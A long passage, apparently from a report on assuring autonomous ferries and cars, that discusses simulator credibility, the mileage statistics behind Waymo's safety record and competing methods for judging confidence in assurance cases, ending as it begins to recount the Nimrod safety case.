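A simulated crossing supports a claim about the real canal only if the simulator resembles the canal in the ways that matter for that claim. In *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS*, Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2020) recommend that developers specify and justify what each simulation is for. Developers should also establish confidence in the modelled behaviour and the simulation software, and make tests as repeatable as possible. If engineers have to alter the system to run it in the simulator, they should justify using the results for the unaltered system.

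A simple simulator can be useful for a narrow question. In *Leveraging Collision Avoidance Robustness to Establish Situational Awareness Requirements*, Løvoll, Karolius and colleagues (2025) used one at DNV to study how sensing errors affect the distance between ships, running each encounter 1,000 times at each level of error. When two ships crossed paths, the average closest distance fell from 358 metres with perfect sensing to about 330 metres once the typical error in the other ship's position (its standard deviation) reached 8 metres. When the ships met head-on, the distance fell only from 374 to about 365 metres, even with larger errors.

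An 8-metre error therefore reduced the average distance in the crossing by about 28 metres. Subtracting the sensing error from the planned distance, as in the earlier example of the ferry in a current, would have missed most of this effect. Errors also change the planner's decisions, for instance by making it alter course more often. Such results could help the ferry's developers quantify the "agreed accuracy" in their contracts.

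However, the numbers would not transfer to Trondheim. Løvoll and colleagues simulated larger ships in open water without wind, waves, currents or shallows, and did not base the errors on measurements from real sensors. Other researchers are working on some of these gaps. For example, *A Robust Simulation Framework for Verification and Validation of Autonomous Maritime Navigation* (2026) includes how weather affects sensors and how water depth limits where a ship can go.

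Until recently there was no internationally agreed way to judge whether a simulator was good enough. According to Highways News' *First international standard for trusted simulation for automated vehicles published*, ISO provided one for automated road vehicles in November 2026, when it published ISO/PAS 34506. Assessors look at how well the simulator performs, how its makers built it, and how the developer uses it. Use matters because a simulator can be accurate for one purpose and misleading for another. DNV's simulator, for example, would be a reasonable choice for comparing levels of sensing error in open water but a poor one for testing docking in a crosswind.

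The standard supports new United Nations rules, which require manufacturers to combine virtual, track and real-world tests and show that their test environments are credible. Manufacturers who follow the standard must still meet those rules. Its principles are also meant to apply to ships and aircraft, so the ferry team could use it, but they would still need measurements from the water. If the simulated ferry stopped within 8 metres and the real one took 11, every simulated encounter would have been too favourable by about 3 metres, however well the simulator was documented.

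### How far a vehicle must travel without an accident

Experience on real roads avoids the question of whether a simulator is realistic, but it takes a long time to accumulate. To calculate the minimum distance, suppose fatal crashes happen independently at a constant rate of r per mile. The chance of driving n miles without one is then e^(−rn).

If that chance is 5% or less, the developer can claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below r, because a clean record would be surprising if the true rate were r or higher. Solving e^(−rn) = 0.05 gives rn = ln 20, or about 3, so the vehicle needs to drive about 3/r miles without a fatal crash. The same rule gave the figure of roughly 300 test calls for the ferry's help button.

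Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied the rule to driverless cars in 2016. American drivers were then involved in about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate meant that driverless cars would have to travel 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would have needed more than 12 years to cover that distance. A single death would have raised the requirement to about 435 million miles.

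A clean record is the easiest case, because a car that is only slightly safer than a human driver will eventually have fatal crashes too. The developer then has to show that there are too few of them to be explained by luck. Suppose a fleet's true rate is 20% below the human rate. Over 13 billion miles, human drivers would be involved in about 142 deaths and the fleet in about 113. A count that averages 142 often varies by 12 in either direction by chance. The gap of about 28 is just large enough to give the fleet about an 80% chance of passing a test at 95% confidence. Proving this improvement therefore takes nearly 50 times as many miles as the clean record.

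More frequent events need far fewer miles. The first three human rates below are the ones Waymo uses for the areas where it operates, and the last is the national rate from 2016:

| Event | Human rate per million miles | Miles needed with no events | Miles needed to show a 20% improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash with any injury | 3.77 | 0.8 million | 38 million |
| Crash in which an airbag deploys | 1.61 | 1.9 million | 88 million |
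| Crash with a serious injury or death | 0.21 | 14 million | 680 million |
| Death | 0.0109 | 275 million | 13 billion |

Under this rule, a ferry trial can establish little about the collision rate. In its public trial in 2022, milliAmpere 2 made 400 crossings in three weeks, according to Vatle and colleagues. Even if none ended in a collision, that would show only that the collision rate is below about one in 133 crossings. Showing that it is below one in a million would take three million crossings without a collision, or more than 400 years at the pace of the trial. The trial also had safety operators on board, so even the weaker claim is doubtful for a ferry without them.

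### Waymo's record

Waymo has driven far enough for a comparison. By the end of June 2026, its cars had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo compares their crashes with those that human drivers would be expected to have over the same distance. The counts below follow from its published rates and reductions:

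| Outcome | Waymo | Expected with human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash with any injury | about 183 | about 1,024 | 82% |
| Crash in which an airbag deploys | about 80 | about 437 | 82% |
| Crash with a serious injury or death | about 3 | about 58 | 95% |
| Crash that injures a pedestrian | 7 | 93 | 93% |
| Crash that injures a cyclist | 9 | 65 | 86% |

Waymo takes data on its own crashes from the reports that American law requires it to file, and data on human crashes from police records in the same counties. It counts every crash regardless of fault. It gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, because busy districts have more crashes. It leaves out human driving on freeways, so the results don't cover them. Fortune reported that Waymo suspended driverless freeway rides in November 2026.

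Waymo also has to measure its own crash rate and that of human drivers in the same unit. In 2022, American police recorded 1.9 crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles, because most crashes involve more than one vehicle. Waymo's mileage covers only its own cars, so its rate should be compared with the second figure. Using the first would make a driverless fleet look nearly twice as dangerous as it is.

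Waymo also increases the injury crash rate for human drivers, because an estimated 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police. This adjustment favours Waymo, and the true share may differ between cities. Without the adjustment, the expected number of injury crashes falls to about 700, and Waymo still has 74% fewer. Critics could also point out that Waymo's cars often drive empty, so fewer people are on board to be injured. Waymo replies that it counts injuries to anyone in a crash, and that airbags deploy whether or not the car is empty.

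### Whether a company can mark its own work

Waymo employees did most of this analysis, but the methods have appeared in peer-reviewed journals, and anyone can download the data and repeat the calculations. In July 2026, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by car insurers, published its own comparison, covering about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024.

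IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) describes how the researchers read the crash reports and counted only incidents they judged a reasonable person would have reported to the police. This excluded events such as a car scraping its underside on the way into a car park. Smart Cities Dive reports that Waymo had 64 such police-reportable crashes, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's rate was therefore 68% lower. For injury crashes alone, it was 81% lower, almost the same difference as in Waymo's analysis.

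The two analyses differ on individual cities. IIHS found a reduction of only 35% in San Francisco and, from little data, a crash rate in Austin 4% above that of human drivers. In Waymo's analysis of injury crashes, San Francisco had the largest reduction, at 90%. The analyses cover different periods and types of crash, and Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that IIHS's low figure for San Francisco may reflect inconsistencies in which crashes count as reportable to the police. The general conclusion that Waymo's cars crash less often is therefore much better supported than a ranking of cities.

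IIHS analysed the data independently, but the crash reports and mileage both came from Waymo, which publishes its mileage voluntarily. Waymo's competitors don't publish theirs, so outsiders can't calculate their crash rates. IIHS considers the current reporting system inadequate for monitoring a large expansion.

### Which human drivers to compare with

Waymo's benchmark includes drivers who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. Streetsblog USA called this bar much too low in a headline. Waymo replies that it wants to measure the effect of its cars on roads as they are now, and that nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive. The comparison is therefore suitable for judging whether the cars reduce injuries, but it can't show directly that they meet the British standard of a careful and competent driver.

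The gap is large enough to allow a rough answer, though. If careful drivers had half as many injury crashes per mile as the average driver, Waymo's cars would still have about 64% fewer than those careful drivers. Careful drivers would need a crash rate below a fifth of the average to match Waymo's.

In a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles with the reinsurer Swiss Re, Waymo had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers overall and 90% fewer than people driving cars from model years 2018 to 2021. Newer vehicles therefore explain little of the difference. A comparison with professional taxi drivers would also be useful, but Waymo has found no public data for one.

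### Rare deaths and new software

Waymo does not publish a separate comparison for deaths because it has not yet driven enough miles for a statistically meaningful one. Its category of serious injuries includes deaths, but it has had only about three crashes in that category, so the true reduction in these crashes could be anywhere from about 85% to 99%. A fleet could in principle reduce serious injuries overall without reducing deaths. A fleet that reduced deaths by 80% would need to drive about 580 million miles to have a good chance of showing this against the national rate.

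In the meantime, Waymo relies partly on simulation. It reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is encouraging evidence about known types of crash, but it can't reveal new types of fatal crash that only a driverless car would cause.

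Waymo's fleet is growing so quickly that most of its experience is recent. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026) gives a total of just over 220 million miles by the end of March 2026. The cars therefore drove about 50 million miles in the first three months of 2026, as many as in IIHS's entire study.

The total still combines many versions of the software. Waymo defends this by pointing to studies of automatic braking, which combine systems from several manufacturers to estimate the technology's benefit. Combining versions is a good way to measure an average effect, but future passengers will ride with the newest version, which could contain a new fault. Vasanthan and colleagues warn that engineers find it hard to predict how an update will affect the behaviour of complex software.

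Suppose a release drives 10 million miles before the next one replaces it. Over that distance, human drivers would have about 38 injury crashes and Waymo's cars, at their average rate, about 7, so a large rise in the release's injury crashes would soon be noticeable. But human drivers would have only about two serious-injury crashes. Even if the release had none, 10 million miles would be too few to show that it was safer than human drivers by this measure, because the minimum in the table is 14 million.

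Miles driven on old software can count as evidence for a new version if the developer argues that the two behave alike where it matters. Assurance 2.0 calls this a substitution, and the side claim that the versions behave alike needs its own evidence. One source is a version of adaptive stress testing that runs two systems side by side and searches for situations in which only one fails. Vatle and colleagues report that researchers used it to compare a new aircraft collision avoidance system with the existing one, and that the stress tests contributed to the new system's certification case. The old miles remain relevant if a long search finds no new failures, but the developer should give them much less weight if engineers have rewritten the planner or changed the sensors.

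### Road miles or an argument from design

People who give priority to evidence from miles driven on the road distrust arguments written by developers, because engineers can analyse only the hazards they think of and real traffic contains others. Smart Cities Dive reports that Jonathan Adkins, who heads an association of American state road safety offices, wants self-driving technology judged by consistent data over millions of miles, not by reactions to a single viral video.

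One argument for using evidence from design is that somebody has to decide whether the first car may drive without a human before it has driven a mile that way. Løvoll and colleagues consider it nearly impossible to cover enough situations with operating data alone, especially at sea, where ships are often built for one purpose and few are alike. Operating data also apply only to the conditions in which they were collected. Quartz (2026) mentions analysts' concern that Waymo's cars drive only on city roads that the company has mapped in advance. Crash statistics also leave out some harms, such as a delayed fire engine.

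Waymo uses its safety case to decide whether a new release is safe enough before deploying it, and later uses its crash record to check whether that process works. This is sensible because the record can either make the company's next prediction more credible or show that its earlier argument missed something.

Bayesian statistics can combine the two kinds of support in one calculation. The developer starts with a degree of confidence based on design, analysis and simulation, and updates it as the miles accumulate. In a cautious version called conservative Bayesian inference, the developer states only part of that initial confidence, and the calculation uses the worst case for the rest.

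Suppose the engineering evidence justifies 90% confidence that a car's rate of fatal crashes is at most a fifth of the human rate. In the worst case, the rate is exactly a fifth if that claim is true, and just above the human rate if it is false, because a car that is only slightly too dangerous is the hardest to detect. With the figures from 2016, about 86 million miles without a death would raise confidence that the car is safer than human drivers to 95%. That is less than a third of Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles.

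The saving depends on the assessor's initial confidence in the engineering. An assessor who started at 50% would need about 340 million miles, and one who started at 10% would need about 590 million. Two honest assessors could therefore reach opposite decisions from the same clean record. Whether anyone can justify a figure such as 90% for a whole safety argument is disputed, but the calculation helps assessors see that they disagree about the engineering rather than the driving record.

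Even with this method, the ferry would have too little operating experience. With the same 90% confidence in the engineering, the team would need more than 900,000 crossings without a collision to be 95% confident that the rate is below one in a million. The team would do better to measure a more frequent event, such as passing within 20 metres of another boat. If the ferry never did so in 300 representative crossings, the team could claim that it happens on fewer than 1% of them. The team would then need a separate argument connecting close passes to collisions, because a ferry could keep its distance from every boat it detects but hit one it fails to detect.

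## Judging whether the evidence is sufficient

Two assessors who agree on every fact about the Trondheim ferry can still disagree about whether its case is good enough. Each has to combine hundreds of small judgements about logs, simulators and reasoning into one decision. Researchers have proposed four main ways to do this: calculate the probability that the top claim is true, count the doubts the team has eliminated, require sound reasoning with no unresolved doubt that could change the verdict, or label every claim true, false or uncertain.

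### Passing probabilities up the argument

An assessor who uses probabilities starts with the evidence and works up through the argument. A figure of 95% for "the sensors locate boats to within 3 metres" is the assessor's confidence in that claim. It is a judgement, and another assessor might say 80%.

When a claim depends on several others all being true, the assessor can multiply their probabilities if those claims are independent. If they may share a weakness, it is safer to add up the doubts, where the doubt in each claim is 100% minus its probability. For two claims at 90%, multiplying gives an 81% probability that both are true. Adding the doubts gives a total doubt of at most 20%, so the probability is at least 80% however the two weaknesses are related.

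Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, no longer recommend either calculation for general use, although they had proposed both. The results shrink with every layer, so the top claim always scores very low, almost regardless of what the argument is. They now choose the formula according to why a claim has several supports:

- If two kinds of evidence support the same claim in different ways, the assessor multiplies the doubts. With 95% confidence from testing and 90% from analysing the code, the remaining doubt is 5% of 10%, or 0.5%, so confidence is 99.5%.
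- If each supporting claim covers a separate situation, the assessor takes an average, weighted by the share of the risk in each situation.
- If each claim builds on the one before, the assessor multiplies, using confidence in each claim given that the earlier ones hold.

The assessor then multiplies the result by their confidence in the side claim that justifies the step. If the assessor is 90% sure that the testing and the code analysis are different enough to be independent, the 99.5% falls to about 89.5%.

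The choice of formula can matter more than the figures put into it. For three claims held with 90%, 85% and 80% confidence, Bloomfield and Rushby's formulas give results from 55% to 99.7%. An assessor therefore has to understand the argument before calculating anything.

A single figure also doesn't show how much evidence is behind it, since 50% could mean balanced evidence or none. In *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments*, Herd, Kelly and colleagues (2026) distinguish these cases by dividing each opinion into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to 1. With r observations for a claim and s against it, belief is usually r/(r + s + 2), disbelief is s/(r + s + 2), and uncertainty is the rest. Four clean crossings would give a belief of 0.67 and an uncertainty of 0.33, while 400 would give 0.995 and 0.005. These formulas don't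 account for whether the trials resembled the planned service. For that, the assessor needs a separate opinion about each link in the argument, and a basis for those figures too.

### Eliminating doubts one by one

In *Toward a Theory of Assurance Case Confidence*, Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein (2012) start from Francis Bacon's idea that confidence in a claim grows as people identify and eliminate reasons for doubting it. They call each specific reason a defeater and distinguish three kinds by what each attacks. Suppose 400 clean trial crossings support the claim that the ferry stays at least ten metres from other boats.

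- A rebutting defeater contradicts the claim: on a later crossing, the ferry passed six metres from a kayak.
- An undermining defeater attacks the evidence: the instrument that measured the distances was faulty.
- An undercutting defeater attacks the step from the evidence to the claim: all the trials took place in daylight, but the service will also run at night.

An undercutting defeater leaves open whether the claim is true. The ferry may be safe at night, but daylight trials give little reason to think so. If the team can't show that a defeater is false, it can change the ferry or narrow the claim, for example by promising the distance only in daylight.

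The team then measures confidence by counting how many of the identified doubts it has eliminated. In a software example, Goodenough and colleagues find eight doubts and eliminate four, so confidence is "four out of eight". They don't reduce the fraction, because "one out of two" would mean the team had considered fewer doubts and had fewer left to deal with.

The count can rise sharply when a probability barely changes. Goodenough and colleagues give the example of a program with four blocks of code, each with perhaps a one in 1,000 chance of a glaring error. Before any testing, an assessor could be 99.6% sure that the program has no such error. A test that runs three of the blocks successfully raises this only to 99.9%, but it raises the count from zero out of four to three out of four. They find the count more informative because it reflects what the team has learned.

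However, the count depends on how the team divides up the argument. The same program has two possible paths through its code, and the same test covers one of them. A team that argues by path would score one out of two instead of three out of four, with the same evidence and the same gap. Goodenough and colleagues therefore warn against comparing scores between arguments. The count also gives a clerical error in a log the same weight as a ferry that can't detect kayaks. It helps the team see what work remains, but it would make a poor pass mark because a team that thought of only three doubts could easily score three out of three.

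### No open doubt that could change the verdict

Assurance 2.0, which limits arguments to five kinds of step, has a stricter goal. In *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2022) want the justification for deployment to be "indefeasible", meaning that the team has considered all reasonable objections thoroughly enough to be confident no credible doubt remains that could change the decision.

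The assessor first checks whether the argument is sound, which has a yes or no answer. Every step must follow from the claims below it, and the evidence must be strong enough to treat the lowest claims as true. The team also searches for defeaters and resolves them. The assessor uses probabilities only after an argument has passed, mainly to decide where more evidence would be worth the effort.

Some doubts can remain unresolved. The ferry might cope with losing one thruster, for instance, but two could fail on the same crossing. The team has to record this residual doubt and show that the risk is small enough, given how likely the failure is and how bad the result could be. Small doubts can add up, so the team also has to count them. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a software-checking tool that produces warnings for people to review. Ten warnings may be acceptable, but a hundred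 would not be.

A formula from their 2025 report shows why doubt about the argument matters. If P is the probability that the argument is correct, the overall risk is P times the risk if it is correct, plus (1 − P) times the risk if it is wrong. Suppose the case for the ferry predicts one collision in a million crossings, but the true rate would be one in 1,000 if the argument were wrong. An assessor who is 90% confident in the argument should expect about one collision in 10,000 crossings, a hundred times the predicted rate. Almost all of that risk comes from the chance that the argument is wrong, so a design with a lower predicted rate would hardly reduce it.

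The team is meant to use indefeasibility to decide when to stop looking for doubts, but people still have to judge which doubts are credible. Learned components make this harder. Bloomfield and Rushby think it may be infeasible to work out after the fact why a machine learning component is safe, because it lacks the kind of design that would provide the reasons. The alternative is to build the system so that its safety hardly depends on the component. On the ferry, a simple separate sensor could stop the boat whenever anything came too close, whatever the vision system had detected.

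### DNV's three values

*Propagating knowledge strength through assurance arguments using three-valued logic* (Hafver, McGeorge and colleagues, 2025) borrows the search for defeaters from Assurance 2.0 but replaces probabilities with three labels. A claim is labelled true or false only if strong knowledge supports that label, and is otherwise labelled uncertain. Most of the authors work at DNV.

Their new rule applies to a step that has a supporting argument and a justification for using that argument to reach the claim. The claim takes the value of the supporting argument if the justification is true, and is uncertain if the justification is false or uncertain.

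| Supporting argument | Claim if the justification is true | Claim if the justification is false or uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| True | True | Uncertain |
| Uncertain | Uncertain | Uncertain |
| False | False | Uncertain |

Suppose the supporting claim is that the test ferry stops within 8 metres, and the justification is that the ferry in service has the same hull, thrusters and software. If the two ferries turn out to differ, the test results, good or bad, no longer show whether the ferry in service stops in time. In ordinary two-valued logic, the justification becomes one more supporting claim, and the distinction between justification and supporting claim disappears.

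When a step needs all its supporting claims to hold, one false claim makes the combination false. If none is false, one uncertain claim makes it uncertain. When any one claim would be enough, a single true claim makes the combination true.

The rule has a weak point in the bottom row of the table. "The ferry stays at least 20 metres from every obstacle" may be a good reason to believe that it keeps a safe distance. If the ferry sometimes passes at 18 metres, the supporting claim is false, but 18 metres might also be safe. Bloomfield and Rushby had already noted that a false supporting claim doesn't generally make the claim above it false. DNV's rule works here only if the justification shows that 20 metres is necessary for safety as well as sufficient. Otherwise, the team would reject a ferry that might be safe, though this is at least a cautious mistake.

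### Four tests of strong knowledge

The labels at the bottom of the argument come from people. Hafver and colleagues consider knowledge strong only if it passes all four of these tests:

| Test | What the assessor looks for |
|---|---|
| Direction | The evidence consistently favours "true" or "false", and is extensive and representative enough to be reliable. The team has actively looked for evidence against its conclusion. |
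| Interpretation | The meaning of the evidence is clear and uncontroversial. The team has tried to uncover biases and unstated assumptions that could change the conclusion. |
| Source | The source is trustworthy and has no conflict of interest, or a trusted party without one has verified the evidence. |
| Method | The team used recognised methods correctly, or qualified independent experts examined any new methods and found them suitable. |

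The simulated search for collisions with milliAmpere 2 would not easily pass the interpretation test, because the researchers had not yet determined how many of the failures required other boats to behave absurdly. Under DNV's rules, the claim that the ferry avoids collisions in such encounters would be uncertain.

A claim that fails a test can still enter the case as an assumption if somebody can control it, either by reliably enforcing it or by detecting when it stops being true and responding. The team may also require another party to control it, if that is a reasonable demand. For example, a wind limit could qualify if the operator measures the wind and can suspend the service. If nobody can control the claim, the team can break it into smaller claims and try again, or label it uncertain.

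Hafver and colleagues illustrate the method with software that looks for cracks in photographs. Its makers want to claim that it detects cracks as well as an expert inspecting the structure close up. Their evidence is that the software and human experts found cracks at similar rates in the same test images. Hafver and colleagues rate this knowledge as strong because the results were clear and they trusted the people and methods behind them.

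But the experts in the test also worked from photographs. The justification for the step is that experts do as well with photographs as they do on site, and the defeater is that they might find more cracks in person. Nobody had strong evidence either way, so the justification is uncertain and, under the rule, so is the top claim, even though the test result is true. The makers also have to assume that the photographs cover at least as much of the structure as a physical inspection would. The authors accept this assumption because somebody can check it.

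The uncertain label gives the makers something specific to check. They could have experts inspect some structures both in person and from photographs, then compare the results. More test images would not help, because the doubt is about the experts.

### One small case, several answers

Suppose the top claim about the ferry depends on ten claims that must all be true, and the assessor is 95% sure of each.

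| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Multiplying the probabilities | About 60%, if the ten claims are independent |
| Adding the doubts | At least 50%, however the claims are related |
| Counting eliminated doubts | Ten out of ten if each claim had one doubt and the team has eliminated them all; nine out of ten if one is still open |
| Assurance 2.0 | Sound if the assessor accepts all ten claims and no open defeater could change the decision |
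| Three-valued logic | True if all ten claims pass the tests; uncertain if one is uncertain and the rest are true |

The assessor's real confidence could be anywhere from 50% to 95%. If the ten doubts all had the same cause, such as a faulty measuring instrument, the claims would all be right or all be wrong, and confidence would be 95%. It would be 50% if only one claim could be wrong at a time.

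Under DNV's method, one uncertain claim makes the whole case uncertain, however strong the other claims are. That can be useful, because an average would hide the weak claim. The method is less useful when small doubts add up. If 100 independent claims all pass the four tests, the top claim counts as true, but if the assessor is only 95% sure of each, the chance that all of them are true is about 0.6%. To be 95% sure that ten independent claims are all true, an assessor has to be about 99.5% sure of each. DNV's tests don't set a minimum confidence for each claim, and the required strength doesn't rise as the case grows.

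Hafver and colleagues mention a version of their rule that uses probabilities. For a single step, with a supporting argument A, a justification B and a claim C:

P(C) = P(A)P(B) + 0.5(1 − P(B))

If the justification is good, the claim is as probable as the supporting argument. If the justification is bad, the assessor knows nothing about the claim and assigns it a probability of 50%. When the supporting argument and the justification are each 95% likely to be good, the claim is about 93% probable. If confidence in the justification falls to 50%, the claim's probability falls to 72.5%.

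An assessor could vary the inputs to see which doubts affect the result most. But the authors warn against the formula, because a figure such as 72.5% suggests more precision than the knowledge supports. The 50% is also a strange starting point for a demanding claim. If the justification is worthless, the formula still gives even odds that the ferry will collide less than once in a million crossings, which nobody should accept without evidence. Labelling the claim "uncertain" avoids giving it these unsupported odds.

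### Implausible results

Formulas can also go wrong in ways that are hard to notice. In a study for NASA, *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, Graydon and Holloway (2016) examined twelve techniques. Three had no usable published example. For each of the other nine, they tried to reproduce the published example, then altered it to see whether the result still made sense, and found a variant with an implausible result.

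In one variant, the argument covered 21 hazards, and the technique gave the top claim a support of 0.801 out of 1. Graydon and Holloway then replaced the good evidence about one hazard with evidence that the protection had failed. Support fell only to 0.765, because the evidence about the other hazards outweighed the evidence of failure. Next, they relabelled 19 of the hazards as a single hazard, without changing the system or what anyone knew about it, and support fell to 0.079.

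Another technique's result barely changed with confidence that the list of hazards was complete. It gave 89.5% confidence that the system was safe when confidence in the list was 85%, and still gave 86.4% when confidence in the list was only 0.1%.

Graydon and Holloway object that nobody had shown that typical engineers would get trustworthy results from these techniques, though they do not conclude that the underlying mathematics is wrong. The main direct evidence was an experiment with 31 master's students and an opinion survey of 21 safety experts. The researchers had used the students' answers both to tune the technique and to test it. The strange examples are also inconclusive, because they show that a technique can fail but not how often it would fail in practice.

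In a 2025 reply, Bloomfield and Rushby argue that the failed hazard could not go unnoticed in Assurance 2.0, because an assessor would reject the argument as unsound before calculating anything. They would also multiply confidence in the rest of the argument by confidence in the hazard list, so 0.1% confidence in the list would reduce 90% confidence in the rest to about 0.09%. They consider the examples of relabelled hazards contrived, because the parts of an argument usually follow natural divisions and confidence in smaller parts would change accordingly.

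The first reply is convincing for glaring failures, but the check for soundness provides the protection, not the formula. The average could still hide a milder weakness. If 19 claims stand at 95% and one at 70%, with equal weights, the average is almost 94%, and somebody has to look at the individual figures to notice the 70%. Weights that reflect risk would solve most of the relabelling problem, because splitting a hazard in ten would also split its weight in ten. But the team would then need trustworthy weights, and Graydon and Holloway found no good source for such data. Bloomfield and Rushby describe the probabilities in one of their examples as "plucked from the air". They have answered most of the specific counterexamples, but they report no experiment of the kind Graydon and Holloway wanted.

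Describing likelihood in words can also cause problems. Bloomfield and Rushby recall that people planning the Bay of Pigs invasion understood the phrase "fair chance" differently, which contributed to its failure. As an opposite example, they cite the space shuttle Challenger, where engineers worried about seals in cold weather but managers relied on numerical estimates that understated the risk.

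### What practitioners do

Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024), in *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*, interviewed 19 people from their professional networks who had worked on real assurance cases. The participants had an average of 16 years of experience in assurance, most often with cars, and 13 were in North America. Two analysts labelled the transcripts independently and then compared their labels.

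All 19 had used review by other people, 12 had used defeaters and nine had used checklists. Only two had applied a quantitative method to a real system. Thirteen viewed such methods negatively and one viewed them positively. The critics doubted that the results were trustworthy, found it hard to turn expert knowledge into numbers, and didn't know how they would defend a figure such as 86% to a regulator.

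The most striking success came from using defeaters. One participant's organisation had been writing safety cases for each release of its product. When it first looked for doubts systematically, it found about 25 previously missed problems, about a dozen of them hard to fix. Participants also complained that they never knew when to stop looking. Indefeasibility is supposed to provide a stopping point, which a team reaches when it is confident that no credible doubt remains, but these participants found that hard to judge.

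The study is good evidence that these practitioners seldom use quantitative methods, but much weaker evidence that the methods don't work. At least 11 of the 13 critics had never tried one on a real system. Of the two participants who had, one was the only person in the study with a clearly positive opinion, and the other's opinion was unclear. The sample was also only 19 people from the researchers' own contacts, so it can't show how common any opinion is in the profession.

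Thirteen participants named extra work as a barrier. Diemert and Weber (2026), in *A Scalability Analysis of Quantitative Confidence Assessment Methods for Assurance Cases*, have since estimated how much work three methods would take, including one of their own. For a case of about 370 nodes, the average across six published cases, they estimate 13 to 26 hours if software fills in sensible defaults for most steps.

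That would be a small part of the cost of building a ferry, but the estimate comes from a model rather than measured times. Diemert and Weber assume that each decision about a piece of evidence takes five minutes on average, and this assumption accounts for most of the total. But judging whether a simulator resembles a canal could take days. They did not model DNV's method, but applying its four tests to 132 pieces of evidence, at five minutes per test, would take 44 hours.

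### Fixed levels or direct assessment

Before work starts, many industries decide how much evidence will be enough. IEC 61508, the standard for programmable electronic safety systems, has four safety integrity levels, and car and aircraft standards have similar scales. Engineers assign a level based on the risk a failure would pose, and a higher level requires more demanding work.

McGeorge and Glomsrud reject such schemes for complex new systems. Past experience justifies the requirements for each level, but they argue that technology and its uses now change too fast for that experience to apply. They would instead assess the argument and evidence directly, using DNV-RP-0671, DNV's 2023 recommended practice for systems that contain AI. It sets explicit requirements for the strength and objectivity of knowledge. If the assessors accept the case, the work behind it was rigorous enough. Otherwise,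 the team has to do more.

Fixed levels are more predictable than direct assessment. A company that supplies thrusters can estimate the cost of a level before it signs a contract, and two assessors can check the same list. Under direct assessment, the supplier may learn that its evidence is too weak only at the end, when more tests are expensive. Direct assessment is also somewhat circular, because the only proof that the work was rigorous enough is that the assessors accepted it, and no outside check would reveal that they had been too lenient.

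Predictability is of little use, however, if the list leaves out what matters. A developer could complete every prescribed review of the ferry's vision software without learning whether it recognises a kayak at dusk. Direct assessment at least requires somebody to ask that question. Fixed levels can also waste effort by requiring work that is irrelevant to the hazard.

Assessors can use both approaches on one ferry. Levels suit the thrusters and power supply, which resemble equipment that engineers have decades of experience with, while the planner and the vision system need direct assessment. To reduce late surprises, the assessors could agree in advance with each supplier on the kinds of evidence they expect, and revise the agreement if the design changes.

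Bloomfield and Rushby also take a middle position. They require sound reasoning at every level of risk, but would accept weaker evidence for less critical parts. They find probabilities most useful here, because a developer can compare the confidence lost with the work saved.

### Whether an autonomous ferry could ever pass

Hafver and colleagues had not tested their method on real cases when they published it in 2025. The crack detector is a deliberately simple example, and for one of its claims they simply assume that the knowledge is strong. A case for a ferry would contain many claims that are harder to label.

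The authors argue that nobody should accept an argument with any remaining uncertainty. Taken literally, this could rule out every autonomous system that operates in public. For example, the claim that the team has thought of every kind of object the ferry may meet fails the direction test, and will probably keep failing it, because the evidence can't be representative of things that nobody has met yet.

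The team could treat the claim as an assumption and have an operator on shore watch for unfamiliar craft. But this works only if the operator notices them, and a low board that the cameras miss may not be visible on the operator's screen either.

The team could instead put the uncertainty into the claim, as McGeorge and Glomsrud recommend for guarantees. For example, it could claim that the ferry meets an unforeseen kind of object on fewer than one crossing in 10,000. That claim can be true even though the future is uncertain. To be 95% confident of it from experience alone, the team would need about 30,000 crossings with no such object, and milliAmpere 2 made 400 crossings in its public trial.

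Assurance 2.0 offers a third option, openly accepting the doubt as a small residual risk. DNV's labels have no place for a doubt that is real but tolerable. This is a serious gap, because a team under pressure to launch would be tempted to relabel "uncertain" as "true" or as an assumption. The tests leave room for this, since somebody has to decide when evidence is extensive enough, when its meaning is uncontroversial and what it is reasonable to demand of others. The rule looks very strict but could therefore be quite lenient in practice. Adding a fourth label for tolerable doubts, and naming the person who accepted each one, would make these decisions visible.

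Graydon and Holloway suggest a basic check for any method of this kind, which is to give several people the same argument and see whether they reach similar results. DNV could do this with one module of the ferry's case, such as the claim about sensor accuracy, after planting a few flaws in the evidence. If the assessors disagreed about which claims were uncertain, or missed the flaws, their mistakes would pass uncorrected through the logic to the claims above.

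## Independent review, regulatory approval and disclosure

A developer writes an assurance case to persuade somebody that a system is good enough to use. Critics consider this aim dangerous because people trying to persuade tend to look for support for their conclusion and overlook hazards. Their main example is a British military aircraft that caught fire in flight after it had been judged safe in its safety case.

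### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had most probably overflowed during mid-air refuelling and reached a very hot duct, in a bay that had no fire suppression and couldn't be reached by the crew. Engineers had fitted the duct in about 1969 and the permanent refuelling equipment in about 1989, so the danger had existed for about 17 years.

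The manufacturer, BAE Systems, wrote the first two phases of the safety case, and a project team at the Ministry of Defence wrote the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, acted as independent adviser. Charles Haddon-Cave led the official inquiry and concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that a careful safety case would have prevented the loss. He found failures at all three organisations:

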